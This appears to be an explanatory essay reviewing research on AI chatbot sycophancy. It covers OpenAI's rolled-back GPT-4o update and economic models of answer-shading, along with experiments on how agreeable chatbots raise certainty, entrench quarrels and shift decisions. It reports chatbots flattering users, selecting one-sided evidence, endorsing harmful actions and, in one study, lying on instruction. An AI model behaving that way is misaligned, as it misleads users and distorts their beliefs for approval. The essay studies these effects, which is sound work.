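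OpenAI's tests before launch didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test specifically for sycophancy and sided with the users. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

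Besides flattering users, the update had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Because the update combined several changes, this episode can't show how much the ratings contributed on their own. It does show that a company can release a chatbot that is more sycophantic than the company wants, a possibility the strategic theory leaves out.

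### Accuracy and approval

The November 2026 study *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* suggests that user approval levels off as chatbots agree more, which would give companies that train on approval less reason to keep making them more agreeable. Researchers repeatedly challenged the answers that four versions of GPT-5.4-mini gave to factual questions. The persona told to put accuracy first ended with 81.9 percent correct, compared with 59.6 percent for the model with no added persona, 44.7 percent for a mildly sycophantic persona, and 8.7 percent for a strongly sycophantic one. On questions without this pressure, all four scored between 53 and 55 percent.

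The researchers then had 200 people each discuss policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four. On a five-point scale, the accuracy-first persona averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary model, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26. But neither sycophantic persona scored significantly better than the ordinary model on any of these measures. In separate tests, the ordinary model agreed with users' stated views more than 70 percent of the time, so people may already have been getting as much agreement as they wanted.

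The study can't show whether people disliked the accuracy-first persona's disagreement or its manner, because the instructions changed both. The researchers also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and the policy discussions had no correct answers, so participants weren't choosing falsehoods over facts.

Lower ratings also don't mean that people will leave, and it is leaving that would affect p, the share of people in the simple model who would use a truthful assistant. Conversations with the accuracy-first persona were about as long as the others, but the participants were paid to take part. Later sections cover experiments that measure demand for a more sycophantic chatbot and people's preference for validating advice about conflicts.

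In a second task, 198 people used the personas for feedback on emails they had written. Those with the accuracy-first persona added more words than those with the mildly sycophantic one, but the final emails were no better or worse. A company comparing the personas would have seen clearly lower user ratings for the accuracy-first one in the first task, but almost no difference in the quality of the finished work in the second.

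### Strong assumptions, and a second provider

Cheng and Reshidi don't fit their theory to usage data, and several of its assumptions are strong. One is that the company commits to a policy that users understand. Cheng and Reshidi argue that this commitment is realistic because companies set their models' behaviour during training, before any particular question arrives. Training does set the policy in advance, but the company may not know exactly what that policy is. OpenAI didn't know how sycophantic its April update was at launch, so its users can't have known either.

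The theory also assumes that the user's prior is correct and that the company knows it. Ana and Ben can't both have a correct prior, so the theory doesn't directly describe a chatbot that serves them both, or how shading affects the gap between them. It may understate how much a truthful chatbot should disagree with someone whose expectations are badly wrong.

Finally, the result assumes a single provider, and competition can change it. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a person who sees answers from two chatbots and has to choose one. One chatbot has the correct answer and the other has no information. The person knows enough to rule out answers that are too far from the truth. In the best outcome for that person, the informed chatbot answers truthfully.

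This outcome holds only if the person favours the more extreme answer when both seem plausible. If they chose at random, the uninformed chatbot would do best by giving moderate answers, which are less likely to contradict what the person knows. Favouring extreme answers cancels this advantage. The uninformed chatbot then makes up answers with the same overall spread as the true ones, so its errors don't lean toward the person's expectations.

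A chatbot's errors become sycophantic if true answers are concentrated near what people expect, or if the chatbot already has the better reputation. People can choose a chatbot they trust even when it gives a safe answer, as long as that answer is plausible. Even in the best outcome, the person sometimes chooses wrongly. If answers range from −1 to 1 and the person's own information is off by up to 0.5, they pick the informed chatbot about 79 percent of the time.

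This result is more hopeful than Mullainathan and Shleifer's, in which competition left the slant in place or made it worse. The results differ mainly because readers who enjoy agreement will pay two newspapers to provide it, while someone trying to identify the better-informed chatbot can reward truthfulness. But the model has other outcomes, including one in which the answers carry no information. If raters reward agreement when they can't tell which answer is better, as the training explanation implies, they do the opposite of what the truthful outcome requires.

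### What would weaken the incentive

The most direct remedy for users is to check agreeable answers as often as surprising ones. In Cheng and Reshidi's theory, this replaces sycophancy with exaggeration, which frequent checking keeps small. People are unlikely to be that consistent, but software could choose answers at random and compare them with outside sources. A confidence rating from the chatbot would be less useful, since the company could shade that too.

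Another remedy is to publish accuracy figures for each subject, ideally from independent testers. In this theory, the company distorts answers because users don't know how reliable the chatbot is on their topic. If they knew, the company couldn't improve its reputation by giving bolder or safer answers. A single headline score in mathematics makes the problem worse because it raises expectations on subjects where the chatbot may be much weaker.

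Companies can also change what they reward. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement, just large enough to stop training from making the chatbot more sycophantic. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. Raters could check the facts before choosing between answers, or users could give feedback after seeing how the advice turned out. Ben might give "no effect" a thumbs-up today and a thumbs-down next year, when the town publishes its second set of injury figures.

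## Experiments in which agreeable AI made people more certain

User ratings measure what people like, but not how an agreeable chatbot affects their beliefs. Dev, the simulated user, became sure of a falsehood because he treated hand-picked facts as a fair sample. Researchers have since tested whether real people make the same mistake.

### A rule about three numbers

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason asked people to work out a hidden rule for sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. They could propose other sets and learn whether each one fitted the rule. Many guessed a rule such as "even numbers going up by two" and then proposed sets that matched their guess, such as 8-10-12. The rule was only that the numbers had to increase, so these sets all fitted, and people took this as evidence that their guess was right.

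Testing a guess this way is often sensible, particularly when what you are looking for is rare, but it fails when the guess is narrower than the true rule. Every set that fits "even numbers going up by two" also fits "increasing numbers", so only a set that the guess rules out, such as 1-2-3, can distinguish the two rules.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths had a chatbot choose example sets of three numbers for people trying to work out a hidden rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. The chatbot's examples fitted the rule, so people could guess the wrong rule without being told anything false.

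In a simplified game, the numbers run from 1 to 20, and a player who has seen 2-4-6 thinks "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. The first rule fits 8 sets of three numbers, and the second fits 1,000 (counting different orders and repeats). If the chatbot picks at random from the sets that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 is 125 times as likely under the first rule as under the second, so seeing it should make the player 99 percent sure of the first. But a chatbot that picks examples to suit the player's guess will show something like 8-10-12 whichever rule is true. A player who doesn't know this still becomes 99 percent sure, even though the example gives no evidence about which rule is true.

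Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Let d₀ be what players have already seen, and suppose they pick their guesses in proportion to how strongly they believe them. If d₁ is an example that the chatbot draws to suit the guess, then for any rule h

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The average belief in h is the same after the example as before it. Of 1,000 players in the simplified game, 500 guess each rule. Those who guess "going up by two" see a set that fits and become 99 percent sure of it. Of the other 500, about 496 see a set that rules out "going up by two", and 4 see one that happens to fit. The average belief in "going up by two" is still 50 percent, but nearly everyone is sure of one rule or the other, and about half of them are wrong.

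For the experiment itself, 557 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, played three rounds with GPT-5.1. In each round they stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. The first example was always 2-4-6, so each player saw two new ones. To count as finding the rule, a player had to name even numbers as the only requirement. Four versions of the chatbot differed in how they chose examples:

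| How the chatbot chose examples | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about examples (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth version had instructions to praise the player's thinking enthusiastically, but none about examples. With that version, 11.8 percent of players found the rule, so there is no sign that adding flattery to the ordinary chatbot made the rule harder to find.

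Players with random examples found the rule five times as often as players with the ordinary chatbot, a difference much too large to attribute to chance. The smaller difference between fitting and contradicting examples (8.4 versus 14.1 percent) wasn't statistically significant, and the one between the ordinary chatbot and contradicting examples was significant only on a one-sided test.

The researchers also describe the ordinary chatbot as statistically equivalent to the one instructed to confirm guesses. But for discovery rates, their test treated differences of up to 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is more than either group's discovery rate. The equivalence is more convincing for confidence, which rose in both groups and fell sharply in the group given random examples.

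Players who never found the rule became 10.5 points more confident in their wrong guesses after seeing examples that fitted them, and 15.8 points less confident after seeing examples that contradicted them. The gap in confidence between the random and confirming groups was about 66 points, but less than 10 of those points came from anyone becoming more certain. The rest came from players with random examples losing confidence in their first guess, so the agreeable chatbot did most of its harm by preventing that loss of confidence.

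Random examples worked better than contradicting ones, possibly because a contradiction can lead people to another guess that is still too narrow. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "going up by two" but fits "even numbers going up by equal steps". A chatbot that always contradicts users is also choosing its evidence according to what they believe, so disagreeing with users isn't the same as being truthful.

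More players dropped out of the random group, where 16.1 percent never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent of those whose examples fitted their guesses. If a sixth of the random group had left early and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would fall to about 25 percent, still about four times the rate with the ordinary chatbot. The departures also weakly suggest that people leave sooner when a chatbot keeps contradicting their guesses, which is an assumption in the second version of the simple model.

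The typical player finished in under six minutes, and people don't start with strong opinions about the sequence 2-4-6. Batista and Griffiths note that the effect could be weaker for political or social beliefs, because people hold them more firmly, or stronger, because developers train models heavily to avoid giving offence.

### Gun control, abortion and a chat about pets

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot had instructions to affirm one group's views on gun control and to question another's. A third group discussed gun control with an unmodified GPT-4o, and a fourth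 talked about owning cats and dogs. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated their support for gun control and how certain they were.

The chat about pets is a useful control because those people also talked to a chatbot but heard nothing about guns. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the affirming chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and increased certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group.

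The unmodified GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted that it would. This doesn't prove that it had no effect, but the clear increase came from a chatbot instructed to agree. In the number game, GPT-5.1 increased players' confidence without such instructions. The difference may be due more to the tasks than to the models. A player who states a guess and waits for an example invites the chatbot to illustrate it, while a question about gun control has two familiar sides that a model can present. On this evidence, training a model to avoid offence doesn't automatically make it worse on politics.

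A second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, switched the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini and separated validation from facts, which an agreeable chatbot usually offers together. Some of the affirming and challenging chatbots offered facts, and others only validated or disagreed.

When the chatbots offered facts, people who talked to the affirming one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the challenging one, but Iyer reports no difference when the chatbots offered none. The one-sided choice of facts therefore seems to have changed attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Similarly, in the number game, the selection of examples was enough to keep people from finding the truth.

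It also bears on whether chatbots need to slant their answers to keep people listening. If people enjoy the validation and the slanted facts cause the harm, a provider might be able to give both sides of the evidence and keep much of the enjoyment. Ben's chatbot could tell him that it sees why the new limit is a nuisance for a van driver, and then tell him the 6 percent figure. But these experiments didn't include a chatbot that both validated people and gave them balanced facts, so this is still a guess.

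People clearly preferred the affirming chatbots and chose to talk to them over the challenging ones. They also considered the affirming chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. After talking to an affirming chatbot, they were more likely to rate themselves as better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

The challenging chatbot still reduced extremity, so people can't all have ignored a source they thought was biased. A strict tolerance limit like the one in the simple model would predict a smaller reduction. The preference for affirming chatbots fits better with the other concern raised by the model, that people will listen to a truthful assistant if they are given one but will pick a different one when they have the choice.

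None of these outcomes measures belief error, but the results do bear on polarisation. If supporters and opponents each moved 2.68 points further from the midpoint of the same scale, the distance between them would grow by about 5 points. That is a small change, though it would come from one brief conversation. The researchers took their measurements straight afterwards, so we can't tell whether the change would fade or build up.

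### Who was in the wrong?

People also tell chatbots about their quarrels, often believing that they behaved well. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 (listed in an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so the rates describe chatbots of 2025.

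For general advice questions, the researchers compared the models with human replies from Reddit and from professional columnists. The humans endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39 percent of the time. The models did so roughly 87 percent of the time on average, which is about 48 percentage points higher and more than twice as often. The paper's summary that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans" is easy to misread because it also refers to percentage points. These rates count only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action, which for the median model were 885 out of 3,027.

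The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so random answers would have sided with the poster about 50 percent of the time. The result shows how often the models disagreed with the community, but it can't separate sycophancy from poor judgement without a matching set of posts in which the poster was in the right.

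A third dataset, whose results are harder to dismiss, contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a piece of work and submitting it. The models endorsed the action in 47 percent of the replies that took an explicit position.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such replies. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum in which the community had ruled against the poster, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the reverse. The agreeing version endorsed users about as often as leading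 commercial models did.

People the AI agreed with rated themselves more in the right than people it criticised, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a scale from 1 to 7 in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined disputes and 0.49 in the real ones. The effects were smallest in the real disputes, perhaps because people knew far more about their own quarrels than a chatbot could tell them. Cheng and colleagues also found that 75 percent of participants who received criticism apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50 percent of those who received agreement.

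People rated the agreeing replies about 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and said they were about 13 percent more likely to return with similar questions. The researchers reported trust as a percentage for the imagined and real disputes, where it was 6 to 9 percent higher. People stated their intention to return right after one conversation, so the 13 percent figure doesn't measure how many would actually stop using a critical chatbot.

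Neither a warmer, more human tone nor being told that a person had written the reply significantly changed how much people felt they were in the right or wanted to repair the relationship. They did rate the same reply more highly if they believed a person had written it. People who thought an adviser was more objective were influenced more by its agreement. The agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so omission may be part of how they influenced people, as in the other experiments.

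These experiments measure how people judge their own conduct rather than whether they get facts right. In the imagined disputes, the Reddit verdict at least gives an outside view of who was in the wrong. In the real ones, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, and the critical chatbot condemned the user whatever had happened, so someone might have come away ready to apologise despite having done nothing wrong. The study shows that chatbots can sway people's view of their own behaviour in either direction, which is worrying whether or not the critical chatbot was right.

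### Welcome errors and AI search

A chatbot can also confirm a belief by accident. Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025), in *The chat-chamber effect*, asked people to find out how many LGBTQIA+ individuals had served as elected representatives, first in India and then in Ireland. Some used ChatGPT 3.5 and others used Google. The researchers then interviewed participants about whether the chatbot had reinforced what they already believed and whether they had checked its answers. They found that the chatbot could give wrong answers that fit people's attitudes, and that people did not check them.

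Unlike a change in support for gun control, this is a false belief about something anyone can count. But the chatbot made things up, as older models often did, and may not have been responding to the user's beliefs. ChatGPT 3.5 is now mostly of historical interest, but people may still leave welcome answers unchecked. If they check unwelcome ones more carefully, they give providers the incentive described in Cheng and Reshidi's theory to shade answers toward what users expect.

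Search engines gave people a way to confirm their beliefs before chatbots did. Batista and Griffiths describe work by Leung and Urminsky (2025), who found that people who suspect caffeine is harmful often search for something like "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects". The results match the query, and people don't realise that their wording has slanted the results. If Ana asked an AI search engine how lower speed limits save lives and Ben asked why they don't work, each could get an accurate answer that covered only the side their question assumed.

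AI search adds another layer of selection because it chooses both its sources and what to repeat from them. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 real search queries to five systems, including ordinary Google search. Only about a quarter of the 100 websites that GPT-4o-mini cited most when it searched the web were also in Google's top 100. GPT-4o-mini almost never cited social media or forums, which made up 13.4 percent of Google's ordinary results.

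These "answer bubbles" differ from filter bubbles because every system received the same queries, with no information about what a user believed. Two people with opposite views who typed the same words into the same system could get the same answer. A finding more relevant to certainty is that words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up about 2.5 percent of the words in GPT-4o-mini's answers without web search, 1.5 percent with it, and 1 percent in Google's AI summaries.

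Readers who see less hedging may become more certain, especially if they never look at the sources. Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on a source inside Google's AI summary in only 1 percent of visits. But some of the drop in hedging may be justified, since a system that has looked something up has less reason to hedge. The audit measured only answers, so it doesn't show that AI search makes people more certain or that people choose AI systems that suit their beliefs.

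### More certain than whom?

The experiments with people use quite different comparisons, and their headline effects depend on them:

| Experiment | What people without the agreeable AI had | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Random or contradicting examples, or an ordinary chatbot | False belief about a rule, and certainty |
| Rathje and colleagues | A challenging chatbot, an ordinary one, or a chat about pets | Political attitudes, and certainty |
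| Cheng and colleagues | Criticism of their conduct | Attitude to their own conduct |
| Jacob and colleagues | Google search | False belief about a number |

In the gun control experiment, people who used the affirming chatbot ended up 4.96 points more extreme than those who used the challenging one. Nearly half of that gap, 2.28 points, came from the challenging chatbot making people more moderate than the chat about pets did. Without the pet chat for comparison, readers might have blamed the whole gap on sycophancy.

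Cheng and colleagues can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of criticism. A gap of 1.04 points in how strongly people felt they were in the right could mean that agreement raised the rating by 1.04, that criticism lowered it by 1.04, or anything in between. If criticism accounts for most of the gap, talking to an agreeable chatbot may leave people about as sure they were right as if they had kept the quarrel to themselves.

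*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five studies, with 3,075 people, that used a neutral chatbot to separate the effects of affirmation from those of challenge. This chatbot presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and two of the studies also included a challenging chatbot. But neutrality is hard to achieve when someone is describing their own behaviour. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval, which would make a neutral control group too similar to the agreeable one and hide part of the effect.

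Comparing an agreeable chatbot with even a perfectly neutral one can't show whether using AI is worse than not using it. The chat about pets is closer to not using AI, since it leaves people with the views they would have had without discussing the subject. But someone who didn't ask a chatbot might ask a friend, who could be just as eager to take their side.

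## Thirty decisions in which agreeable advice narrowed differences

A chat about pets is only a stand-in for not using AI, so a more direct test is to have people make the same decision with no chat. The economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann did this for a wide range of decisions in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Their chatbot mostly argued for what people already leaned toward, yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together.

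The experiment ran in March 2026 with 1,510 Americans and 30 tasks, which included estimating a tax bill, splitting $1,000 between savings and shares, and deciding how much the government should spend to cure a disease. The tasks came from an earlier study, so the researchers couldn't pick ones that suited a particular result.

Each person did ten tasks. After reading each task, they said which way they were leaning. In about a third of the tasks, they then made their final choice immediately. In the rest, they first talked for a few minutes to one of two chatbots, both running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The ordinary chatbot had instructions that imitated products such as ChatGPT. The more sycophantic one had the same instructions, plus a line telling it to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

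### From a leaning to a choice

In one task, three strangers each have $3 and secretly decide how much to put into a shared fund. The researchers multiply the fund by 1.2 and split it equally. Each dollar contributed therefore pays 40 cents to each member, so the group gains 20 cents overall but the contributor loses 60 cents.

One participant leaned toward not contributing much. The opening message to the chatbot, which participants could edit but usually didn't, stated this leaning. The ordinary chatbot agreed that holding back was tempting, but warned that everyone could end up with less. When the participant said they would normally give at least half, it suggested giving 40 to 50 percent. It also calculated that they would lose 60 cents on each dollar they gave, and that if all three gave everything, each would finish with $3.60. The participant contributed $1.61.

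Another participant with the same leaning got the more sycophantic chatbot, which said to trust their instincts and that it was fine to put their own money first, and they contributed nothing. The researchers counted three points for the participant's leaning and three against it from the ordinary chatbot, compared with two for and none against from the sycophantic one. These are only two conversations, which the researchers chose as illustrations, and neither contribution was right or wrong.

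### A smaller gap

That even split wasn't typical. On average, 62 percent of the points the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. The paper's main measure of sycophancy is the sum of two differences. The chatbot raised a typical argument for the higher option in 41.0 percent of conversations with people leaning that way, and in 26.9 percent of conversations with people leaning the other way. For arguments favouring the lower option, the figures were 39.1 percent when they suited the user and 24.5 percent when they didn't. The two differences add up to 29 percentage points, so a typical argument was about 14 points more likely to come up if it suited the user. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the sum was 59 points.

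Without a chat, people who leaned toward the higher option ended up 1.03 standard deviations above people who leaned toward the lower one. A standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary, and using it makes choices in dollars and percentages comparable. The ordinary chatbot moved the higher-leaning group down by 0.11 and the lower-leaning group up by 0.10, shrinking the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap shrank by only 0.03, which isn't distinguishable from no change.

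So the extra sycophancy cancelled most of the benefit, but it didn't push people further apart than if they had never talked to an AI. As the earlier experiments suggested it would, it did widen the gap between the two groups' confidence that the higher option was right, by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat.

In the seven tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The estimated reduction from the more sycophantic chatbot was smaller, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the other 23 tasks, we know only that people moved closer together. They may sometimes have been moving toward the chatbot's own view. In the financial tasks, for example, people leaning toward the higher option came down by 0.17, while those leaning toward the lower one barely moved.

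The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change was at least marginally significant in only 10. The gap widened by an at least marginally significant amount in only one task, deciding what to pay for two bags of coffee. Three tasks were yes-or-no choices, where a person can only keep their answer or switch to the opposite one, so random changes tend to narrow the gap. Replacing those three choices with ratings of certainty reduced the overall narrowing from 0.21 to 0.13 in an analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks.

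Even the smaller figure would have surprised most experts. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3 percent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. The question about sycophancy came first in the survey, which may have nudged respondents toward that answer.

The experts may have had different situations in mind. The average chat lasted three minutes, the chatbot kept its replies to about two sentences, and people made their choice straight afterwards. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted. People also give up a leaning they have just formed about a fishing puzzle much more easily than a view on abortion. An earlier version of *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* said that AI advice "depolarizes" choices, but only the button people had clicked defined the two sides. The October version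 describes the choices as converging, which fits better.

Few of the tasks touched on anyone's identity. In those with a moral or social side, the narrowing was only 0.07 and could easily have been zero, although it wasn't significantly different from the narrowing in the other tasks. The researchers suggest that validation may outweigh information in politics and personal conflict.

### Subtracting the slant

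Why would one-sided advice bring people together? The paper's explanation is that users expect a chatbot to take their side, and allow for it. In its model, the chatbot has an honest estimate s and sends the message

m = s + βd

where β is the size of the slant and d is +1 or −1, depending on which way the user leans. A user who expects a slant of β̄ subtracts β̄d from the message, then moves a fraction w of the way toward what is left. If the users start Δμ apart, the gap between them changes by

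w[2(β − β̄) − Δμ]

Only the *unexpected* part of the slant, β − β̄, works against convergence. To see this with numbers, put Ana at 20 percent and Ben at 0 again, with an honest estimate of 6 and w = 0.5:

| Slant | Slant users expect | Ana hears | Ben hears | Ana ends at | Ben ends at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
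| 10 | 4 | 16 | −4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

In the second row, Ana hears 10 and subtracts 4, while Ben hears 2 and adds 4. Both arrive at 6, so the slanted reports are just as informative as the truth. In the third row, the users are naive and take the same reports at face value, so they converge less. In the last row, they allow for the usual slant, but the chatbot slants its reports more than that, like the more sycophantic one in the experiment. The −4 means Ben hears that injuries rose by 4 percent. The gap would grow beyond its original 20 points only if the unexpected slant exceeded 10 points.

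Even sophisticated users who know the chatbot's average slant would learn more from a truthful chatbot than from an unpredictably agreeable one. In the model, the weight w that users give the chatbot is the variance of their prior belief divided by the sum of three variances: those of the prior, the error in the chatbot's estimate, and the slant. If the first two are both 16 and the slant is perfectly predictable, w is one half. If the slant also has a variance of 16, w falls to one third. Users then rightly rely less on the chatbot, and the gap shrinks on average only to about 13 instead of 10.

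Real slant is also harder to undo than a number added to an answer. If Ana's chatbot doesn't mention the towns that kept the old speed limit, she may suspect that something is missing, but she can't tell from that that injuries there fell by 4 percent. Selected facts could still mislead Dev, the simulated user, even after a warning.

The best evidence that people make allowances for slant is that the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 among participants who used AI tools at least weekly, compared with 0.10 among the rest. Frequent users presumably know better what to expect, but they also found the chats more useful, so they may have given the advice more weight. In the model, people who expect more slant should also converge more at any level of slant, yet with the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap narrowed by 0.03 in both groups. The estimates are too imprecise to reject the model,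 but they provide little support for it.

### Can people learn what to subtract?

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by similar amounts in people's first five tasks and their last five. If people were correcting for its slant, they had probably learned to do so before the experiment. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn this kind of correction from an assistant's track record.

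Students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic, probability and general facts. They then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer. Some students learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did.

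The table gives the share of students who switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation. The first three rows come from two experiments that used a question the student was unsure about. The last two come from a third experiment, which used the question the student had answered most confidently and correctly.

| Student's own answer | Assistant's record | Told the correct answers | Not told |
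|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Unsure | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Unsure | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Confident and correct | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers trusted the always-wrong assistant much less than the always-right one. Students who didn't learn them trusted both about equally (the difference between 38 and 48 percent isn't statistically significant).

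Even with feedback, many students adjusted less than they could have. On a question with two options, an assistant that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because you can pick the other option. Someone who spotted the pattern would have kept their own answer in the fifth conversation, but 61 percent of the unsure students switched. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent would have switched by chance. The same group followed the assistant's advice despite rating its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

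Students without feedback could somewhat distinguish the assistant's true claims from its false ones. In the early conversations of the third experiment, the assistant won 81 percent of disagreements when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. But students who had resisted its false claims didn't become warier of the assistant. Trust seems to start high and fall only when people see proof of errors. In a fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and adults from Prolific, the assistant won 83 percent of disagreements in the first conversation, compared with 50 percent for human advisers.

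Students also couldn't tell why an assistant had been wrong. Those whose assistant was always wrong thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception were about equally likely. The subtraction in the model requires users to know which way the errors lean. Users would need to move the answer back if it was slanted toward their own beliefs, but only give the advice less weight if the mistakes were random.

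These assistants lied regardless of what students believed, and constant agreement might be easier to notice. According to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, people became sceptical when a chatbot changed its opinion to match theirs and complimented them. When it changed its opinion without the compliments, they noticed much less, and many found it more authentic.

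The students had no money at stake, and people might learn faster when their mistakes have consequences. But the students' feedback was unusually good because it was immediate and certain. Ben would have to wait a year for the town's next injury figures, and figures can't settle questions of value.

### Does a little agreement help?

Under the simple model, some agreement might lead people to consider facts they would otherwise reject. If so, opposing arguments should narrow the gap more when the chatbot also offers many supporting arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for this pattern and found no evidence of it for either opposing arguments or objective facts. This is a weak test because the researchers didn't assign the mix of arguments in each conversation, which partly depended on what the user said. It also tests agreement in substance, since it counts supporting arguments rather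 than praise.

Praise may work differently. When the assistants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues argued against a student's answer, flattery in the opening message was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of persuading the student, after controlling for features of the student's first message. The experiments did not randomize flattery either, so it may not have caused the difference. If flattery does persuade people, it could help a lying chatbot as much as an honest one.

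The bigger obstacle is that Conlon and Schwardmann had no truthful or even-handed chatbot. Their ordinary one was already sycophantic. They compared two levels of agreement with no chat, but tested nothing less agreeable than the ordinary chatbot. One of their regressions relates the gap after an ordinary chat to the share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user. It implies a narrowing of about 0.2 at 62 percent, the actual average, none at about 78 percent, and about 0.35 at an even split. These figures are projected from correlations, so they are only rough, but they suggest that less agreement would narrow the gap more. The participants may also have had little urge to reject the other side's arguments, and the case for a middle setting depends on that urge.

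The other argument for some agreement was that people might abandon a chatbot that didn't offer it. After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one for a later task, knowing that their choice might count. They rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference was only marginally significant. The choice of model mattered more, since participants were about 5 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o.

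Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a sycophantic AI, but they compared it with one that criticised the user. The two results are consistent if people like a chatbot that supports them but gain nothing more from even stronger support. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* found a similar levelling off in user ratings.

Companies may have settled near that level. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including several released in 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments overall, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. Sycophancy has shown no significant upward trend since 2024, so commercial pressure doesn't seem to be making chatbots more agreeable. It's still unclear whether users would put up with a fully truthful chatbot, because nobody in this experiment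 could try one.

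## Political conversations with AI that agrees, corrects or surprises

Few of those 30 decisions related to which party a person supports. In politics, people respond to who is speaking as well as to the argument, and they usually expect allies to agree with them and opponents to disagree. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot breaks those expectations.

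### An opponent who agrees

In September 2025 the researchers recruited 1,983 American adults who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Each person chose a political issue that mattered to them and wrote their position on it. They then had up to four exchanges with GPT-4.1, which spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. For example, a Democrat who opposed US tariffs might talk to a Democratic or a Republican chatbot, and either one might oppose tariffs or defend them.

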